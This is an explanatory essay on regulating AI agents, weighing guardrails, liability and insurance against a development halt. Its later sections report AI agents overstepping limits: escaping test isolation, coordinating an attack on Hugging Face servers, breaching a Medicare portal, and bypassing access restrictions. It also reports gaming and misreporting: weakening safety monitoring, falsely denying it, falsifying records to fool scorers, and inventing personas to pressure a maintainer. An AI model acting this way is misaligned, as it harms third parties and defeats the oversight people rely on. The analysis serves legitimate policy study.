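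The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties attached to an agent depend mostly on its use. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. Its provider must build in activity logging and a way for a person to oversee and stop it, and must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. An employer using it must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties would not normally apply to an agent that buys toner. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

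The Act also places duties on the companies that make the underlying models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its introductory text also excludes models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, unless those processes are essential to something it provides to others or affect people's rights.

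**California's** law took effect in January 2026 and goes furthest on internal use. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and regularly summarize for the state any assessments of the risk from their internal use of frontier models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

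The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The law may therefore work mainly through publicity and by protecting employees who report serious dangers.

China's *Implementation Opinions* divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. Users keep the final say, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide which uses to allow and can require companies to register their agents, test them and recall faulty ones. Agents for ordinary office work are regulated more lightly, mostly through self-assessment and industry rules.

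The same document promotes agents across the economy, and Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Stricter rules may be coming. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao lists agents among three areas of Chinese AI regulation that developed in July 2026, and sees a shift from broad principles to more detailed, operational rules.

The firm with the toner problem would probably not have to report it to an AI regulator under any of these five. It would largely choose its own guardrails, or adopt those its insurer or customers required.

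### What developers disclose

A firm choosing an agent would want to know how the developer had tested it, but that information is often missing. The *2025 AI Agent Index* looked for public information in eight safety-related fields for each of 30 prominent agents. It found none for 135 of the 240 fields, or 56%.

Only four of the 30 AI agents studied had their own formal safety and evaluation documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Developers often publish tests of the underlying model, but those tests don't show how the model behaves once a company connects it to a browser and a payment card.

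The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% had responded by publication, and four of the 30 provided substantive comments, according to the project's notes on the AI Agent Index. Browser agents, which can click and type on websites as a person would, operated at the top two of five levels of autonomy, and users had little opportunity to intervene during a task. Business agents also tended to have more autonomy in use than during design, so a firm that watched one closely during setup might see much less of what it did later.

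The index is already dated, since 24 of the 30 agents launched or received major upgrades in 2024 or 2025. It also covers only public information. Developers may run tests they don't publish, and a large customer may be able to demand the results before signing a contract, but a firm of 200 people probably can't.

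## Would guardrails hold up under the same competition?

Guardrails cost money and can slow agents down, so a company or country that insists on them might lose business to one that doesn't. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, writes that a company with a stricter standard than its rivals "simply falls behind them", and that American guardrails would be symbolic at best if China and Europe followed different rules. Bessent makes the same argument against a pause. If Fauchet is right, the argument also defeats guardrails, which many opponents of a pause prefer.

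### The case for guardrails without a halt

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, agrees with Bessent about competition but still wants limits. Its paper *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* argues that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI development. It adds that states can still steer development if they act before AI systems become too autonomous for them to govern.

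Anna August, who audits AI systems, makes a more specific proposal in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026). A university had hired August to check an agent that answered students' general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. The agent had started opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody kept an official record of it because no rule required one. August, who stands to gain from compulsory audits, would make companies register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their finished products. None of this requires anyone to slow down, so a country could adopt it without waiting for its rivals.

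Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for opposing restrictions on AI models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in June 2026, they argue that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands is a brittle defence because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls work tolerably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the frontier within months. To keep dangerous models from spreading, governments would also have to restrict downloadable models, license each release and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. Even then, one invention that made training cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

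Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to damage. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding and fixing flaws in their software, and companies that make DNA to order would screen what customers ask for. These defences work no matter who built the attacker's model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. They admit that earlier transitions were rough, with 15-year-olds able to take down leading shopping sites, and that the US government has been bad at this kind of work. They wrote before the summer's calls to slow down and were arguing against limits on releasing models, but their objection about rivals catching up applies to a halt as well.

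Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of Cognizant, published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) in TIME on 28 September. Cognizant is an IT services company that helps other companies use AI. A month later, Kumar told investors that AI agents were the most significant opportunity in business computing since digitization, and listed "secure AI" among four areas of growth (Gandharv, 2026, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*). The company therefore stands to earn more both when AI improves and when its customers worry about AI.

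There are good reasons to think guardrails could survive competition that would end a halt by one country. Buyers want agents that don't waste their money. A rule at the point of sale binds foreign and domestic sellers alike. Liability and insurance can make careless companies pay for the damage they cause. Most guardrails also cost far less than halting development.

### A $2 million safeguard

Suppose a safeguard for a company's agents costs $2 million and would prevent expected losses of $1 million to the company and $5 million to other people. Buying it would make society $4 million better off but the company $1 million worse off, so the company declines. If it bought the safeguard out of conscience, a rival without it could undercut the company.

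Liability changes the company's decision. If victims recover a share r of their losses, the safeguard saves the company 1 + 5r million dollars, which exceeds its $2 million cost once r is above 20%. The company therefore has a financial reason to buy the safeguard even if most of the harm goes uncompensated.

But victims can't collect more than the company has. Suppose the $5 million represents a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster, and the company's assets are worth $50 million. Even with full liability, its expected payment is only $0.5 million.

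| | What the safeguard saves the company | Does it pay $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| **No liability** | $1 million | No |
| **Victims recover 10% of their losses** | $1.5 million | No |
| **Victims recover half** | $3.5 million | Yes |
| **Full liability, ample assets** | $6 million | Yes |
| **Full liability, rare disaster, $50 million in assets** | $1.5 million | No |
| **The same company with compulsory insurance for the full $500 million** | About $6 million | Yes |

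In the last row, the insurer would have to charge about $5 million more if the company went without the safeguard. This works only if an insurer is willing to sell the policy and can tell a good safeguard from a bad one.

A government could also require the safeguard. If more than $1 million of the harm to others would fall inside its borders, the country gains from the rule whatever other countries do. Making its own firms' agents safer gives a country much of the benefit at home, whereas pausing alone leaves it exposed to whatever its rival builds. This is the main difference between guardrails and a halt, and it shrinks when the danger crosses borders. A computer worm released by a careless foreign agent would do just as much damage in a country with strict rules for its own agents.

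Aviation shows how a rule at the point of sale works. Airbus can't sell a plane to an American airline until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design, so the rule gives Airbus no advantage over Boeing. Amodei used aviation as a model in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay that proposed compulsory outside tests of the most powerful models for four kinds of danger. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that failed, as the FAA can ground an aircraft.

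But competition can weaken inspection. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 Max to match a new Airbus, and persuaded the FAA that pilots who already flew the 737 needed no simulator training. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China then grounded the plane two days before the United States did, which shows that a country can protect its own passengers without an agreement, even when the regulator in the maker's country has failed.

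A rule at the point of sale has two other weaknesses. Sellers may stay away from a strict market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The rule also doesn't protect the companies that use agents, even though it treats all sellers alike. A German manufacturer that has to buy the $2 million safeguard competes abroad with manufacturers that don't, and it will probably complain to the German government.

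### What insurers will cover

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. If the toner firm's agent bought smoke alarms that didn't work and a visitor was hurt in a fire, an insurer whose policy included that wording might refuse to pay.

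The exclusion wording is optional, but insurers are interested. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) reports that by April, at least six large insurers had filed their own AI exclusions with state regulators, and Americans had brought more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI. The insurer Berkley called its exclusion "absolute", according to *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (Jones Day, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too, and most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

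Insurers that cover cyberattacks have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, not excluding it. The difficult cases have no attacker. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one itself and expose customers' data. A policy written for break-ins may not cover that.

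Some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 firms against separate accidents because only a few will claim in any year. If one faulty update made all 10,000 claim at once, the premiums would fall far short of the losses.

When an exclusion leaves a large company without cover, it has to bear the whole loss, which gives it a strong reason to buy the safeguard. The company with $50 million in assets still can't lose more than that, but it no longer has an insurer to examine its agents or offer a discount for better ones, and its victims may get almost nothing.

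Insurance so far does little of what supporters of guardrails expect from it, but the market could still become more useful. Some British insurers are writing explicit AI cover into their main business policies, while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Munich Re and a few specialists sell policies for particular AI failures. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has called for a more nuanced approach than a broad exclusion, which he said could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

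### What buyers want, and what safeguards cost

Fear of rogue agents is leading companies to limit how much their agents decide for themselves, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). That supports the argument that buyers will demand reliable agents. But buyers mainly want to protect themselves, and in the example that protection is worth $1 million of the $6 million. Most buyers evidently weren't insisting on published proof of safety in 2025, when only four of the 30 agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* had their own safety documents.

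Cautious buyers of AI agents also face competition. A workplace expert quoted in Dunham (2026), *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, said that companies face their own prisoner's dilemma over deploying AI. If a firm makes its agents wait for human approval, it loses some of the speed it bought them for, and a competitor that skips approval may face no consequences for years.

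There are few good figures on what guardrails cost. Altman acknowledged in September that monitoring and safety cases have "significant costs", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Altman thought the costs were well worth it but gave no amount.

OpenAI puts the extra compute needed for its new monitoring at 20%. As a rough estimate, a developer with a fixed amount of compute that monitored everything would have 83% of it left for the work itself. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research would run at about 91% of full speed and lose roughly a month a year, about as long as OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 combined.

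A delay of a month a year is small compared with a six-month halt, but it accumulates. If the developer started three months ahead, a rival that did no monitoring and moved at the developer's old speed would catch up in nearly three years. The developer would probably lose less ground than this, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this closely and a rival that learns from the leader would slow down too.

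Many guardrails cost much less than that. The toner firm's card limit costs it almost nothing, so dropping it to save money would be foolish.

### Rules that gave way

The EU postponed some of its main AI rules before companies had to follow them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including incident reporting, now start in December 2027, as Anna August notes. The European Commission presented the delay as part of a drive to make European businesses more competitive, although the technical standards that companies needed were also late. In 2025, the Commission had dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. But member states have until 9 December 2026 to extend a separate EU law on defective products to software, including AI, so that people injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving negligence.

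In the United States, Trump cancelled Biden's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office in 2025. Six months later the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race", which promised to cut red tape, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. That left regulation to the states, but only California and New York have put enforceable duties on frontier developers, according to Just Security, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. California passed its law after the governor vetoed a more ambitious bill.

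Some people in Washington wanted to get rid of the state laws as well. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that some officials and their allies had treated these modest transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes the laws were meant to prevent. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, he was still warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026).

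But the competition argument hasn't always succeeded. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, a Democrat and a Republican have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put the California and New York approach into federal law, including reports on developers' internal use of their models. OpenAI said in September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

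The rules that survived, in California and New York, make developers disclose information but don't let regulators stop a release or demand particular protections. A proposed federal framework would require a test by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before release. But CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Understaffing at the centre would therefore make the test close to meaningless.

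Competition with China isn't the only reason for this. Companies lobby against rules that would cost them money, and some legislators doubt the danger. But governments have kept rules that place little burden on developers and avoided those that could delay a model, as one would expect if the competition argument is right.

### Models that anyone can download

Some guardrails work only if the seller operates them. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor requests, filter answers and close accounts. It can't do any of this once a user has downloaded the model. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. Rules that apply at the point of sale are hard to enforce when people can copy the model for free.

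The toner firm could still use a downloaded model fairly safely. Its card limit, permissions and activity records work with any model, and a regulator could fine the firm for leaving them out. A criminal gang would leave them out deliberately and avoid inspection.

Refusals by the leading sellers therefore keep a dangerous ability from criminals only until a downloadable model has it too. For hacking, that currently takes six or seven months. Kapoor and Narayanan would use those months to repair vulnerable systems. Anton Leicht is less hopeful that this will be enough. *Locked Down* argues that the worst incidents have come from safety-conscious developers only because nobody else has models that dangerous yet. Leicht expects less careful developers and people with bad intentions to eventually get such models, and thinks governments will not tolerate the result.

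Guardrails compare badly with a coordinated halt on this point. As long as the frontier keeps advancing, each new ability becomes available without guardrails some months later. If all American and Chinese developers stopped, downloadable models could at most catch up to the frontier as it stood then, apart from any improvements users made themselves. A halt by the United States alone would help much less, because Chinese companies release the strongest downloadable models and would keep improving them.

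Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that no such halt is available, and that trying to impose one could do harm. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that drastic measures driven by fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. Their own proposal has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but it requires thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to repair their systems faster than attackers' models improve.

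### Which guardrails last

Fauchet's claim is too broad. A company that limits what its agents can spend or delete protects itself, and a rival without such limits may well lose more money than it saves. Liability or a national rule can add protections for other people in the same country. Exporters will object to the expense, and the EU's delay shows that governments listen to such objections, but a country can still benefit overall from keeping the rule.

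The competition argument is much more damaging to guardrails that slow down developers and mainly protect people elsewhere, such as close monitoring of internal research or a power to block the release of a new model. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The pressure is weaker than under a halt, because losing a month a year is easier to bear than standing still, so a developer could hold out for longer. But it could also abandon a guardrail with less chance of being noticed, since hardly anyone outside would know that it had cut its monitoring by half, whereas everyone would notice if a halted company started training again.

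One objection to a halt is that China would carry on, and the same objection applies to some guardrails. An agent that buys toner can have strict limits whatever China does. But expensive safeguards inside a frontier laboratory would require rivals to accept similar limits and be able to verify each other's compliance, much as a halt would.

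## Do guardrails cover the dangers that prompted the calls to stop?

Safeguards inside frontier laboratories are the most exposed to competition, and they are also the ones that might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack, so a rule that took effect when a model was sold would not have covered it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

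Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and OpenAI did not plan to test Hugging Face's defences. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

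Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July, they reached the internet and left one another messages.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

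The agents had already worked out the answers to their exercises, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about fooling the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They went from controlling part of one server to administering several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, according to Dubach's (2026) summary of its account in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

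Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began to suspect its agents only after an alert on 19 July about an attack on its own systems. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, it connected the two attacks.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

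This part of the account comes from OpenAI alone. The outside investigators had six days on site, and their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its response from the investigation. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse it. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

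### Four more incidents

On 19 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency and took non-public data from there. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public, and staff found the message the following afternoon.

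Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He was angrier about the delay, which he said was "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The case matters because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, even as an exercise.

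On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July, with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure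 the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on a person being vigilant.

**Real websites.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam and later complained that the incident took two months to detect and report.

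| | Stage | Guardrail that applied or was missing | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Evaluation, after similar behaviour in training | Isolation failed; customer safeguards and monitoring of the agents' reasoning were missing | 8 days from break-in to alert |
| **Medicare portal** | Internal; OpenAI found it while reviewing training and evaluation runs | The usual customer safeguards were missing | Up to 54 days |
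| **OpenAI's monitoring** | Internal use | Monitoring applied, but agents weakened it | Unclear |
| **British test** | Evaluation by a government institute | Hacking filters were off; nobody monitored the runs live | Up to 3 days |
| **Real websites** | Evaluation and internal use | Access limits applied, but Claude got around some of them | About 2 months in one case, including reporting |

### Which rules would have applied?

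No customer was using the agent in any of the five cases, but this doesn't mean that agents behave well once customers have them. Developers found several of these cases by searching their own records, and they searched hardest where they had left safeguards off. The university agent opened students' personal files in ordinary use, and the public heard of it only because its auditor wrote an article. A proper limit on that agent's permissions would have prevented the problem, as it would for the firm buying toner.

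But rules on sale and use would have done little about these five. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the research model that OpenAI kept for itself. The EU's AI Act would mostly not have applied, because of its exemptions for research, testing and internal use.

California's law does cover internal use, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the law didn't require a report. The agent that denied weakening the monitoring comes closer to meeting the definition, but a company would still have to judge for itself whether the risk had materially increased.

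Companies also had no agreed practice for reporting misbehaviour by their AI agents. In September, independent researchers revealed that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki over about two months, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, Fortune reported. OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. It said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications, SiliconANGLE reported.

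Legislators could close much of this gap without limiting capabilities by requiring developers to isolate and monitor internal agents and to tell victims within days. METR has proposed that companies log every incident of this kind and let independent investigators examine the worst, according to The Decoder. These guardrails would slow developers down, and outsiders could hardly check compliance unless evaluators worked inside the companies, as Amodei proposes.

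### Were these ordinary failures?

People who prefer guardrails can point out that these incidents did little damage and had causes familiar to anyone who manages computer systems. OpenAI gave agents access to a shared service that they could misuse, then ignored an alert. AISI left an internet connection open. Anthropic had four earlier incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during one outside partner's hacking tests. In those tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says, "The cause was not a model deciding to break out."

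Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) largely supports this reading. In those four cases, Claude only tried to solve the exercise it had been given, and it sometimes tried to stop. It never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

One of the Australian experts Scimex quoted after the attack on Hugging Face wanted common standards for the organisations that design, test and run these systems. The expert said "the AI went rogue" can't become a way of shifting responsibility away from them. On this view, calling for a halt makes a management failure sound like something beyond anyone's control.

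The best evidence that guardrails would have worked comes from OpenAI's own tests after the attack. When OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. The company's current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since required such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

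These results are preliminary and come from the company responsible, but they are plausible, and I think they show that better guardrails could have prevented this attack. Guardrails might still not be enough next time. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. They would be far less dangerous than 700, since the attack depended on many agents sharing what they found. But a single agent found the exposed passwords that let the others into Hugging Face, and a more capable one might need less help.

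An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test on 27 June and let the test continue. The company's new 30-minute limit for resolving serious alerts is an improvement.

Hacking tests pose a harder problem because testers have to remove some safeguards to learn how dangerous a model could be if someone else removed them. During such a test, the developer depends on isolation and monitoring, and the isolation failed in July. A company could run fewer of these tests, but it would then know less about the model it was about to sell.

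### What a stronger group of agents could do

Amodei, by contrast, thinks the agents did little damage because they weren't capable of more, so he warned of a stronger group within 6 to 12 months. He also rejected the idea that this was one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei's warning assumes that capabilities will keep growing fast, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that the agents' behaviour will improve much less than their abilities. There is good evidence of fast growth, at least in hacking. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity within two months of the attack. Amodei called the forecast "my worry" and gave no calculation for either the date or the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The period he named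 begins in March 2027, so it may soon be clear whether he was right.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In October, AISI replayed the July scenario in a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be limited to situations they recognise as tests.

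Several findings from July also suggest that permissions weren't the only problem. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, because the training had rewarded some of it. Limiting what an agent can reach doesn't remove that habit, and the agent carries it into later tasks, where the limits may have gaps nobody has noticed.

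Clearer instructions might not remove it either. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others. Anthropic reported that when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

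The agents also tried to falsify their own records, and guardrails depend on accurate records. At least 20% of the agents the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering, and at least 96 transcripts contained false entries. Those entries were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That seems to conflict with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

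Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That was her personal view, and there have been further incidents since, though none as serious. But the agents in July were clumsy enough to crash a service, and a plan that relies on early warnings depends on future agents being just as easy to notice.

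Guardrails on agents would help even less against recursive self-improvement, the other danger that led Amodei to call for pacing. An agent that invents a better training method for its developer is doing its job within its permissions, but thousands of agents doing that job well could produce models that nobody understands. A developer could limit how much compute its research agents use or require people to approve each new method. But limits strict enough to matter would slow the improvement of frontier models, so they would amount to pacing.

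### Low risk for a temporary reason

In an August report on the risks from its models, Anthropic judged the risk of misalignment leading to catastrophic harm to be low as of July 2026. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

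METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is awkward for a policy that relies on guardrails alone, because such a policy lets capabilities grow, and limited capabilities are the main thing keeping the risk low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance each year of attempting something catastrophic and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The annual risk is

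*2% × 1% = 0.02%*

Now suppose its successor is just as likely to try but has a 50% chance of succeeding against the same defences. The annual risk rises to 1%, fifty times as high, even though every guardrail is still in place. To bring the risk back to 0.02%, the developer would have to cut the chance of an attempt from 2% to 0.04%, improve its defences until attempts again succeed only 1% of the time, or do some of both.

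Supporters of guardrails can reply that defences improve too, so guardrails could keep up. Developers can use stronger models to monitor agents and find security flaws before the agents do, and the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic added after the summer are clearly better than their earlier ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

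But someone has to be able to tell whether they are keeping up. AISI reported in December that newer models are becoming harder to oversee. If a developer can't reliably measure how likely its models are to attempt something catastrophic, it can't know whether it has reduced that likelihood enough to offset a fiftyfold rise in their ability to succeed. METR's judgment also goes out of date quickly. It applied to Anthropic's models as of July, and the company has since released the more capable Claude Fable 5.2.

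## Can guardrails and a conditional halt be combined?

Under a conditional halt, companies keep improving their models, with guardrails in place, until a stated condition is met, then stop or slow down until a second condition is met. For example, a developer could agree to stop if it can't tell whether its safeguards are keeping up, and resume when it can. People who disagree about the danger can sign the same agreement, because those who think the first condition is many years away expect to lose nothing by signing. They may be less willing to honour the agreement if that condition is met much sooner than they expected.

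### Amodei's three steps

The first step in Amodei's plan is to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company. According to ABC News, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as the finished models, and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. If evaluators had been at OpenAI in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, they could have asked why agents were exchanging messages.

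Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, while the evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. Amodei also wants governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators.

In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps needn't come in that order. For the third, Amodei describes four possible agreements, from most to least feasible. The last two columns of the table follow from what inspectors could and couldn't see.

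| Agreement | What each country gives up | What the others would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses**, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing | Secret weapons programmes, and whether developers stop users from building weapons |
| **Tests before release** for risks such as hacking, perhaps through a global standards body | Some time before each release | That the tests are genuine and cover the model actually released |
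| **Speed limit on recursive self-improvement** | The fastest part of its progress | How companies use AI in their own research |
| **"Full pacing", or a pause** | Much or all of its further progress | That nobody is secretly training a more capable model |

Amodei's order roughly matches how much each country gives up, but not how easily the others could check its compliance. The Soviet Union gave up little by signing a ban on biological weapons, yet it broke the ban. Tests before release would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI never meant to release it.

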